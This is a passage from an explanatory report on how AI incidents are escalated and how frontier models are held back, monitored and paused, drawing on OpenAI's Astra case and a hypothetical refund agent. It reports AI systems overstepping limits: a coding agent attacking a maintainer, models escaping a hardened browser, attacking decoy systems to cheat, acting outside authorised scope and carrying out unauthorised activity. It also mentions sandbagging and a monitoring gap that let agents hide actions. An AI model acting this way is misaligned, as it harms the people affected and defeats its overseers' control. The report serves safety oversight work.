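| Danger before harm | Firms may report significant cyber threats | Only a model that deceives its developer | No duty to report |
| Repeated small incidents | Count as one if they share a cause, occur within six months and together meet the test | No rule for combining them | No rule for combining them |

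DORA has the most usable thresholds, partly because banks had years of practice with earlier reporting rules and could count clients and transactions. Nobody has a comparable unit for measuring manipulation or loss of control, but an AI developer could adopt DORA's rule for repeated incidents.

### Ten incidents and eight questions

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, tested how well rules of this kind pick out the incidents that matter. They wanted to know when an incident in one country should go to others for a joint response. After reviewing AI laws and incident rules in finance, health, aviation and other fields, they narrowed 27 possible criteria to eight, which an assessor works through in order:

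1. Was AI a cause? If the evidence is unclear, the assessor keeps the incident open while others investigate.
2. Is the system in scope? The framework excludes no field, not even the military.
3. Has one of three emergencies occurred? These are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, an uncontained theft of a dangerous model's weights, and a developer's inability to confirm that it can correct or shut down its system. Any of them leads to immediate escalation.
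4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor adds up their harm.
5. Has the incident caused harm in one of ten categories, and is that harm at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Do countries have to work together to contain its spread or respond to it?
7. Does permanent harm in one country have consequences for others that require them to coordinate?
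8. Did a near miss or hazard reveal a weakness that may affect other developers or countries?

A "yes" to the fifth, sixth or seventh question means escalation. A "yes" to only the eighth leads to what Gomez and colleagues call an "alert", a warning or offer of support to other countries. The assessor discards all other cases.

The scale in the fifth question is meant for whole societies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses a similar five-level scale with the same ten categories. Its top level is more than a million deaths for physical harm and at least $100 billion for financial loss. A retailer that adopted such a scale would probably never rate an incident as severe, so companies need their own scales.

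Gomez and colleagues then applied the eight questions to ten documented incidents.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up spying on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok created sexualised images of people without their consent, including minors | Escalate |
| OpenAI disclosed that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
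| Russian military intelligence funded the mass production of fake news with AI | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites seeded AI training data with propaganda, which ten chatbots then repeated | Escalate |
| Researchers opened an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained 1.5 million access tokens | Warn |
| An AI coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Warn |
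| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

Two of the discarded cases fit poorly with the criteria as written. Under the first question, a case stays under consideration when AI's role is unclear, yet the ricin plot was discarded even though AI's role in it was unclear. The second question excludes no field, yet Gomez and colleagues present the targeting case as a test of a military exclusion. The framework may have changed between its longer and shorter versions, but if its designers apply it inconsistently, officials who have to decide quickly will too.

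The exercise also exposed four design patterns in existing rules that cause people to miss incidents. The longer version of the paper describes three of them, and a shorter workshop version adds the fourth.

The first is waiting for confirmed harm. A developer may discover that someone has copied its model's weights, but the first injury could happen months later in another country, where the people able to measure the harm don't know about the theft. The developer would have no way of connecting the two, and it has little incentive to report the theft. Gomez and colleagues base their account of SB 53 on a second definition, which California's Labor Code applies to employees' reports. FindLaw's copy shows that this definition also counts property damage. The duty on developers is therefore narrower than they describe, which strengthens their point.

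The second pattern is judging each incident separately, so that a large number of small harms never reaches anyone senior. The third is a threshold written in legal language that nobody can test quickly. An engineer on a night shift can't tell whether a chatbot has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend choosing measurable substitutes before an incident, and suggest that rehearsals with real cases can show which thresholds are hard to use. The retailer's count of refused claims is one such substitute.

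The fourth is applying rules designed for discrete events to ongoing harms. The distress among ChatGPT users had no start date and no moment when someone would have filed a report.

Gomez and colleagues also criticise severity scales for ignoring who suffers the harm. A chatbot that encourages a delusion is more dangerous to someone with psychosis than to someone without it, but both cases get the same grade on existing scales. The researchers suggest raising the grade when the victims are children or otherwise vulnerable. The retailer could likewise raise the grade when a customer can't afford a new heater until the refund for the old one arrives.

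This was a desk exercise with only ten cases. The two Russian cases also overlap, since they share an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The researchers wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the outcomes, with no independent set of right answers to compare against. They also knew how most of the incidents had developed, while an official would have to decide from the first confused reports. They tested no large set of routine incidents, so the exercise can't show how many false alarms the criteria would produce. Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might reach different decisions and recommend testing the criteria with several organisations. The four patterns are better supported than the criteria, because a reader can check most of them against the laws themselves.

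### Small harms that add up

The Grok case shows most clearly why assessors need to add harms together. Thousands of people acting independently made the images, so no single user was responsible for the total. Gomez and colleagues put the peak rate at about 6,700 images an hour. One image can do lasting damage to the person in it, but an assessor who graded images one at a time would probably not place any of them at the top of a scale built for national disasters.

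Under the fourth criterion, an assessor combines incidents that have a common root cause and occur within a set period. That period is about 30 days if the incidents share a technical component, 60 if they arise from similar uses or affect similar people, and 90 if different models develop the same behaviour. The images all came from one feature of one product, so they count as one large incident, and the developer could have applied this rule without outside help. When similar harm is spread across several companies, only a body that receives reports from all of them can see the pattern.

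A cumulative total works less well for a harm that never stops, because it depends mainly on how long someone has been counting. Gomez and colleagues propose a trigger for these harms based on abnormal change. People first agree on what counts as the harm, then measure it continuously to establish a normal level. They escalate when the rate jumps, stays above normal for a set period, or crosses a fixed limit.

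For the refund agent, a jump could mean an hour with more than 10% of decisions wrong, and a sustained rise could mean three days in a row at 1.5% or more. The fixed limit would remain at 2.1%. With the slow drift described earlier, the sustained-rise trigger would fire at the end of the seventh day, after $26,880 of extra losses, while the fixed limit alone would fire at the end of the eleventh, after $63,360. The retailer would have to check far more than 240 decisions a day to detect such a small rise reliably.

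The trigger has to use a rate, because a count also rises when more people use a system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) recommends estimating harm and exposure separately, where exposure means the opportunities for the harm to occur. If the refund agent's requests double and complaints rise from 100 to 150, the agent has become less harmful per request. The framework calls a trend "escalating" when harm per use is rising and exposure is steady or growing, and "concentrating" when fewer people are exposed but each faces at least as much harm as before.

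Public data rarely supports such a calculation. In the AI Incident Database, Mengesha and colleagues found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because three of the 2025 entries described large groups of users. Nobody could set a reliable normal level from figures like these. Developers hold much better data, but a developer that sets its own normal level in private also decides what counts as abnormal.

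A trigger based on change has another weakness: it treats whatever was happening when measurement began as normal. If 500,000 people a week are in distress and the number holds steady, the trigger won't fire. If staff keep updating the normal level, for example by comparing each day with the week before, a slow drift may never set it off either. The fixed limit is meant to catch both cases.

### Near misses

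Suppose a clerk notices that a new instruction file, due to go live in an hour, would send every refund to the same bank account. Nobody has lost any money, so a scale based on actual harm gives the event the lowest grade, even though the file could have misdirected up to $960,000 on a normal day.

Staff should grade a near miss by what could plausibly have happened, and ask what prevented it. If an automatic check had blocked the file, the company's defences would have worked. Instead, the clerk caught it by luck, and she may be away when the next one arrives. Because no harm is under way, the retailer can treat the event as amber and investigate without pausing the agent. Gomez and colleagues similarly respond to near misses with a warning, as in the Moltbook case.

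They found no binding AI rule that requires companies to report near misses, although aviation and the chemical industry have long experience with such reporting. DORA comes close by letting firms report significant cyber threats that have not yet caused harm, if they are likely to materialise and could have serious effects. The retailer needs a similar filter, because the head of payments would soon stop reading the reports if she received one for every typing error in an instruction file.

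### Harm that nobody can undo

Two incidents can cost the same on the first day but have very different consequences. The retailer can ask customers to return mistaken refunds, and some will, but it can't undo the disclosure of an account number to a stranger. A score that combines size and likelihood treats these cases alike, which is why Gomez and colleagues give irreversibility its own criterion. The AI Act makes irreversibility a condition only for disruption of critical infrastructure, and SB 53 does not mention it.

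They break the question into four parts, each of which depends on the one before. Can anyone stop the process causing harm? Can the people responsible regain control of the system? Can they restore the system and its data to their earlier condition? And can society recover, for example by trusting the same source of information again? An assessor may be able to answer the first within hours and the last only after years. In the Russian propaganda case, a developer can block a website, but may have to retrain its model to remove what the model has already learned from the site.

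For each part, the assessor estimates D, the share of the change that nobody can reverse, from 0 (complete recovery) to 1 (no recovery). Gomez and colleagues also sketch a formula for the lasting damage, I = (C × N × D) + Cr, where C is the cost per person or organisation affected, N is the number affected, and Cr is the cost of reaching a new normal. If the retailer recovered 70% of the money from its 2,400 mistaken refunds, D would be 0.3 and the lasting loss would be $57,600 plus the cost of the recovery work. For a leaked account number, D is close to 1, and the retailer may not learn C until someone uses the number.

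Early in an incident, nobody knows the value of D, so Gomez and colleagues tell assessors to start from the worst value consistent with the first reports and lower it as evidence arrives. They draw on a 1974 argument by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed that avoiding an irreversible step has extra value when people expect to learn more later. An assessor who grades an incident too high can correct the grade the next morning, but if the first grade is too low, the time to contain the leak may already have passed.

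This approach causes more false alarms, since an assessor can imagine permanent harm from almost any incident. The retailer can limit them by listing in advance the few irreversible actions its agent could take, such as disclosing bank details or deleting the only copy of a customer's records. Staff would start from the worst case only for those actions, and grade an ordinary bad refund by its amount.

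## Capability thresholds: holding back a model before it has done harm

Most of the refund agent's amber and red levels depend on harm that has already begun. That is acceptable for refunds, because the retailer can survive the first few hundred mistakes, but it would be a poor rule for a model that could help someone shut down a power grid, because the first mistake might be disastrous. Developers of such models therefore also use capability thresholds. They test what a model can do, usually while they are still building it, and must add safeguards or halt development if it crosses the threshold.

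The retailer could set its own small capability threshold. Before a new version of the agent goes live, engineers could put it in a copy of the payment system and instruct it to raise its own refund limit. If it succeeded even once in 300 attempts, they would have to move the limit to a system the agent can't reach. The agent might never do this unprompted, and no customer would have lost money yet, but a fraudster could exploit the ability later.

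### High and Critical

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI wrote it to prevent "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 500 people would count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53 but not as severe harm under OpenAI's definition.

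Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by automating attacks that skilled hackers already carry out. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. A model reaches "Critical" if it could create a new kind of danger. Safeguards must then be in place during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model, because an insider could misuse it, a thief could steal it, or it could cause damage by itself during training.

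In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many well-protected systems that society depends on. A zero-day exploit is code that attacks a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

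OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. If the results are unclear, experts investigate further, for example by using the model to attack real software. They test a version that almost never refuses a request and give it the best available tools, since a determined attacker would try to get around refusals. An internal panel then judges all the evidence, so a high score alone is not enough to conclude that the model has crossed the threshold.

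### Astra in August and September 2026

In early August 2026, OpenAI tested an unreleased model called Astra. After a few days of results, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and announced this on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. It also extended automated monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quoted a White House official as saying that the company had told the administration voluntarily.

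"Cannot rule out" describes an alert, not a confirmed crossing. OpenAI acted on it anyway, 25 days before it had confirmation.

By 18 August the slowdown had grown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some Astra training continued under the new requirements, while a significant number of other Astra jobs waited for engineers to move them to more secure environments. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models did.

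On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that Astra might have seen some of those flaws in its training data, so they built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

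In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, staff gave each model extremely hard tasks and placed decoy systems nearby that it could attack to cheat. Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first.

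### Did OpenAI follow its own rules?

The 2025 framework replaced a beta version that OpenAI (2023) had published in December 2023. The two versions set different conditions for continuing.

| | 2023 text | 2025 text | What OpenAI did with Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Critical cyber capability** | Exploits across all software projects, or new attacks from a broad goal | Exploits in many hardened critical systems, or new attacks from a broad goal | Suspected it on 7 August and confirmed it on 1 September |
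| **Further development** | Only if safeguards reduce the risk to "high" or below | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard; safeguards must also sufficiently minimise the risk | Paused work that missed the new security requirements and continued some of the rest |
| **Release** | Only if safeguards reduce the risk to "medium" or below | Only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Judged the safeguards sufficient on the day it confirmed Critical |

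The 2025 threshold is easier to cross because it doesn't require a model to defeat all software, which hardly any model could be shown to do. But the conditions for continuing became harder for an outsider to check. In 2023, a model could be released only if it scored "medium" or lower with its safeguards on. For cybersecurity, "medium" meant roughly that the model made skilled attackers much more productive, for example by halving the time they needed for key tasks. The 2025 text has no equivalent scale for the risk that remains, and the company's decision-makers decide what "sufficiently minimise" means.

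Read literally, the 2025 instruction to "halt further development" required more than OpenAI did, because some training and testing of Astra continued. OpenAI has two possible defences: it had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, and the halt lasts only until the company has "specified" suitable safeguards. OpenAI published a list of new controls on the day it announced the problem. If that list counted as a specification, a company could end a halt by writing a document. The requirement that safeguards actually reduce the risk during development is stricter, but OpenAI also decides when it has met that requirement.

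The framework was probably only one cause of the pause. In its September post, OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident in July, which did not involve Astra. The threshold alone might have led to a shorter pause.

OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August it promised to do so. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company thought the old version no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks after the promise, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. In late October, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026) still cited the April 2025 version.

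Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* collected reactions to the August pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety work. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom thought the effort was legitimate, but said how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and how hard it is to verify that a model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend. California's attorney general is much more critical of OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state has sued the company, alleging that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

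The Astra case is good evidence that a developer will slow down for several weeks after a test result. It is much weaker evidence that the written rules decided what stopped or for how long, because OpenAI could have defended a shorter or longer pause under the same rules.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of a capability test

About eight weeks after the Astra decision, OpenAI released another Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to its paying ChatGPT users and to outside developers. It cost half as much to use as the model it replaced. Help Net Security notes that OpenAI's own example of work for Terra is copying invoice details into accounting software. OpenAI kept the safeguards it had built for Astra, as its framework allows. Reusing safeguards saves a lot of work, but a mistake in the original judgement will carry over to every later model that reuses them.

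In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

A capability threshold could not have separated these models. OpenAI released both Astra and Terra despite rating them Critical, so that rating alone would not have kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public. OpenAI objected to GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour. A highly capable model can be acceptable if it does only what it is asked to do, but if it oversteps, its capability makes the problem worse.

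OpenAI's rules already partly covered this. The 2023 text required dependable evidence that a Critical model would not begin Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to, and the 2025 text treats a misaligned model as a separate danger from a malicious user. But neither sets a numerical limit on how often a model may exceed its instructions. Developers need such a limit because every model will probably exceed its instructions occasionally. A rate of one task in 10,000 could be tolerable for a model that reads invoices but not for one that can break out of a hardened browser.

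### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them. Axios reports that the company rolled back this pledge in February 2026, when it published version 3 of the policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Behrens and Özcan's late-2024 finding that the policy committed Anthropic to halting development is therefore out of date.

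Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer paused while others kept training and releasing models without strong safeguards, "that could result in a world that is less safe". The least careful companies would then build the most advanced models.

This argument is strongest for long pauses. Suppose a careful developer is 13 weeks ahead of a careless one. After a two-week pause it is still 11 weeks ahead, but after a six-month pause it is 13 weeks behind. So the argument supports limiting how long a developer pauses alone, but gives much less reason to drop short pauses.

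Any developer can also make this argument. Most developers probably think of themselves as the careful ones, and if they all reason this way, none will pause. Anthropic may still be right about its rivals, but its conclusion suits its commercial interests, so there is reason to look for evidence beyond the company's own word.

OpenAI's framework addresses the same problem more narrowly. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. This clause applies only after a rival has released such a model, whereas Anthropic's new policy seems to require only that a competitor be close behind.

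Anthropic slowed down even after dropping the pledge. Axios reported that in August the company maintained that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. By the end of November, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it had decided to delay the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks, and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents. But when a company has made no pledge, outsiders have no stated condition to hold it to, and no way to tell when it should have slowed down and didn't.

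### When a promise to pause protects people

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features that developers' safety policies have in common, in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A promise of this kind protects the public only if three things are true:

1. The developer can measure the capability before it becomes dangerous.
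2. The developer will keep its word while competitors carry on.
3. Someone can recognise when the safeguards are good enough to continue.

Pausing at a capability threshold assumes that the measurement will come in time, that the developer will keep its word, and that someone can judge the safeguards. If the first assumption is wrong, the pause comes too late. If the second is wrong, there is no pause, and if the third is wrong, the pause may end too early. Critics have a serious objection to each assumption.

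#### Measuring the capability in time

It is easier for a test to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. Suppose a model can build a certain attack in 1% of attempts. Evaluators who make 50 attempts have a 61% chance of seeing no success (0.99^50), while an attacker who makes 500 has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluators would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once.

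OpenAI accepts that one round of testing gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. A model might also perform below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework instructs staff to find a testing method that overcomes this, or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

Some thresholds are also hard to detect early. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical capability in AI research is that a model produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and does so for several months. No one can confirm this until the company has already had months of very fast progress. OpenAI labels it a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier sign, an AI agent that is better than human research scientists.

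Developers can also misjudge their own models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

A developer doesn't have to wait for certainty before acting. OpenAI acted on Astra when it could not rule out Critical capability. If Astra had turned out to be only High, the false alarm would have slowed work for some weeks, and the company would have kept the better security. Acting early also gives engineers time to build safeguards. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, about seven months before it designated one as Critical on 1 September.

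This reply works only for dangers that the developer already tests for. OpenAI had a cyber threshold and cyber tests, but a model could develop a dangerous capability that has no threshold or tests.

#### Keeping the promise under competition

A company may find a voluntary promise harder to keep than to make. Anthropic changed its pledge when it judged that keeping it could do more harm than good. OpenAI can also rewrite its framework, which it says includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If pausing is one of those practices, a regulator may have no power to require it. Both companies were also preparing for expected public share sales, which makes delays more costly.

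OpenAI also scaled back a related promise. In September 2026, Altman said that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. OpenAI announced the programme in November, with staff from four research organisations, but critics told Boise State Public Radio that it fell far short of that promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangement over time.

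However, OpenAI did slow down more than once, and says that this weakened its competitive position. It also has reasons to be cautious besides its promises. Freedman argued that more of its researchers would have left without the August pause, and the company had already lost several senior safety staff. An employee who disagrees with a decision can find another job fairly easily, and a developer can't replace its best researchers in a few weeks.

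These examples show only that a leading developer will accept delays of some weeks. They leave open whether it would accept a delay of a year, which a very dangerous capability might require.

#### Recognising adequate safeguards

Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% means that about one trick request in 12 got past the model's own refusals. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including separate programs that check requests and tighter limits on suspicious accounts, which should lower the overall risk. But someone still has to decide how low that risk must be before OpenAI can release the model.

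Even if a model attacks no decoys in 300 tests, its true attack rate could be as high as about 1% (with 95% confidence), and a model that makes a million decisions a week would have many chances to attack. OpenAI notes that its figures describe behaviour under test conditions, not normal use.

Other dangerous industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases an aspiration and said that AI developers find it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

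The usual answer is that people can recognise bad safeguards even if they can't prove that good ones are sufficient. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape from their test environments and reach the internet. An escape gives the company a clear reason to delay release. If no model escapes, the strength of that evidence depends on how capable the attacking models are, so the people running the test should include some who would benefit from finding a flaw.

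This makes the assumption that safeguards will be adequate the weakest of the three. A developer can respond to uncertainty about a capability by acting early, and other companies or governments can press it to keep its commitments. But when the evidence about safeguards is ambiguous, the decision is made by people whose company loses money each week they wait.

### A threshold shared between laboratories

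On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and a series of capability thresholds that no developer should pass without demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would focus on whether people can reliably monitor what a model is doing. The proposal builds on an essay Pachocki published eight days earlier, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

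OpenAI complains in the post that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. How much a shared standard would help depends on what developers want. Suppose each of two developers would value the possible outcomes as follows:

| Outcome for one developer | If it most wants to win | If it most wants both to be careful |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 |
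| It continues while its rival pauses | 4 | 2 |
| Neither pauses | 1 | 1 |
| It pauses while its rival continues | 0 | 0 |

A developer that most wants to win does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. Two such developers will both continue and get a payoff of 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had paused. Information alone won't change their behaviour, so they need a penalty for continuing. A developer that would rather both paused will pause if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will too. A shared test with published results could be enough to get two such developers to pause.

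OpenAI presents itself as a cautious developer but, as InfoCom points out, its proposal doesn't say how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments might have. One developer that mainly wants to win could therefore undo the arrangement for the rest.

The proposed measure has problems too. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, along with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. Models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. If a model assigns probability P to a text of N tokens, its perplexity is P^(−1/N). For example, a model that assigns each correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

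A model's perplexity depends on how its developer splits the text into tokens. Suppose two models give exactly the same probability to a 100-word passage. If the first model treats each word as one token and has a perplexity of 16, and the second splits each word into two tokens, the second has a perplexity of 4. Its score looks much better, but it predicted the passage equally well. Laboratories could correct for this by measuring per word or per character, but they would also have to agree on the text and make sure that no model had been trained on it.

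Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch. He also accepts that it misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI published its own perplexity figures, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

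Perplexity could still be useful as an early trigger, although it also doesn't show whether a model can break into a browser or will stay within its instructions. Developers can easily calculate it throughout training, so they could all stop at a shared limit and run the slower, more specific tests. They would need a second test that outsiders could repeat to decide whether to continue. To test a developer's monitoring, an outside team could plant examples of misbehaviour among a model's ordinary work and count how many the monitors catch. A developer that missed too many would have to improve its monitoring before training the model further.

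## Layered alerts and human review

Developers test a model's capabilities only occasionally, and specialists can spend weeks studying the results. Once a system is in use, someone has to spot possible problems among thousands of routine actions and decide quickly whether they are real.

### Why alerts come in layers

The refund agent makes 500 decisions an hour. A clerk needs about three minutes to read a claim and compare the receipt with the returns policy. Checking every decision would therefore take 25 clerks on duty at all times, and the retailer bought the agent to avoid paying for that staff.

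It can arrange its checks by cost instead. A simple program checks all 500 decisions and flags anything odd, such as a refund larger than the original purchase. Suppose it flags 50. Another AI model, which costs more to run, reads those 50 claims with their receipts and clears 40. A clerk reads the remaining ten, which takes half an hour.

OpenAI monitors its most capable models in a similar way. According to Business Today, automated detectors look for suspicious patterns, reviewer models examine what the detectors find, and investigative agents can read the full record to decide whether a person needs to intervene.

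This saves a lot of work, but a bad refund that the simple program passes never reaches the model or the clerk. If the program flags 90% of bad refunds, the model keeps 90% of those and the clerk recognises 80% of what is left, the three checks catch only 65%. Another reviewer after the clerk would remove some false alarms but could not recover anything the program missed. The program should therefore flag refunds more readily than the later checks, which can correct its false alarms but not its omissions.

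The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found a gap of this kind at OpenAI. Agents could have used it to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every such weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

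Checks should also have different blind spots. If the retailer uses the same model to approve refunds and to review them, an altered receipt that fools the agent will probably fool the reviewer too. Somebody should reread old records, which is slow but can find what live checks missed. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, and has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

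### How often a refund alert is right

The retailer also checks a random sample of 50 decisions each hour to catch faults that the simple program can't detect. Three or more errors in the sample trigger an alert.

In normal operation, 1% of decisions are wrong. The chance of finding exactly k errors among 50 is C(50, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(50−k), where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k decisions from 50. This gives a 60.5% chance of no errors, 30.6% of one and 7.6% of two. The remaining 1.4% is the chance of three or more errors, which would trigger a false alarm. At one check an hour, that is about one false alarm every three days. If a fault raises the error rate to 20%, the same calculation gives a 99.9% chance of an alert.

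A check that catches 99.9% of faults and gives a false alarm only 1.4% of the time sounds very reliable. But most of its alerts will be false, because faults are rare. Suppose a fault begins in one hour per thousand, or about once every six weeks. In 100,000 hours there would be:

- 100 hours in which a fault begins, nearly all of which raise an alert
- 99,900 normal hours, of which about 1,380 raise an alert

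Only 100 of those 1,480 alerts are real, so an alert is right about 7% of the time.

The retailer can improve on this by immediately checking another 50 of the hour's decisions. Nearly all of the 100 real faults will raise an alert again, but only about 19 of the 1,380 false alarms will. Someone who sees both alerts can be about 84% confident that there is a fault. If the second sample raises no alert, the chance of a 20% fault falls to about one in 10,000.

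These figures assume that the agent either has its normal error rate or is wrong 20% of the time, that a fault is present for the whole hour in which it begins, and that staff have repaired any earlier fault. They also assume that each decision is wrong independently of the others and that whoever checks the samples makes no mistakes. The two samples must be independent, given the agent's true error rate. If the checker has misread a new returns policy and marks good refunds as bad, she will do the same in the second sample, and the 84% confidence will be unjustified.

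The number of errors also matters, so the reviewer should see it with the alert. The next table uses the same assumptions.

| Errors among 50 decisions | Chance that a 20% fault has begun |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04% |
| 4 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 6 | 84% |
| 7 | 99% |

Exactly three errors are evidence against a 20% fault, which usually produces about ten. A count of three is more likely to be bad luck in a normal hour. Six errors suggest losses of $4,800 an hour, above the retailer's red level of $4,000, so the person on duty should pause the agent. With three to five errors, she can first ask the clerks to check another sample. How confident she needs to be before pausing the agent depends on what a needless stop would cost.

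Milder faults are harder to find. If the error rate rises to 3%, the hourly sample raises an alert only 19% of the time, and both samples do so less than 4% of the time. The retailer can also combine four hours of samples and raise an alert at six or more errors among 200 decisions. This catches a 3% fault 56% of the time, about as often as four separate hourly checks, with less than a third as many false alarms. The four-hour alert is too slow for a 20% fault, which would cost $32,000 in that time, so the retailer needs both alerts.

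### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

People are tempted to wait for more evidence when an alert has a 7% chance of being right. In August 2026, OpenAI tried to prevent this by deciding in advance what to do if the evidence remained unclear.

Under the rule OpenAI published on 18 August, a likely violation of a critical security boundary raises a highest-priority alert, which pages the company's safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

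Here the work may continue only if responders prove that nothing is wrong, whereas they usually have to prove that something is wrong before they may interrupt it. An engineer who is unsure after half an hour therefore doesn't have to argue for a pause against a colleague whose training run will lose a day.

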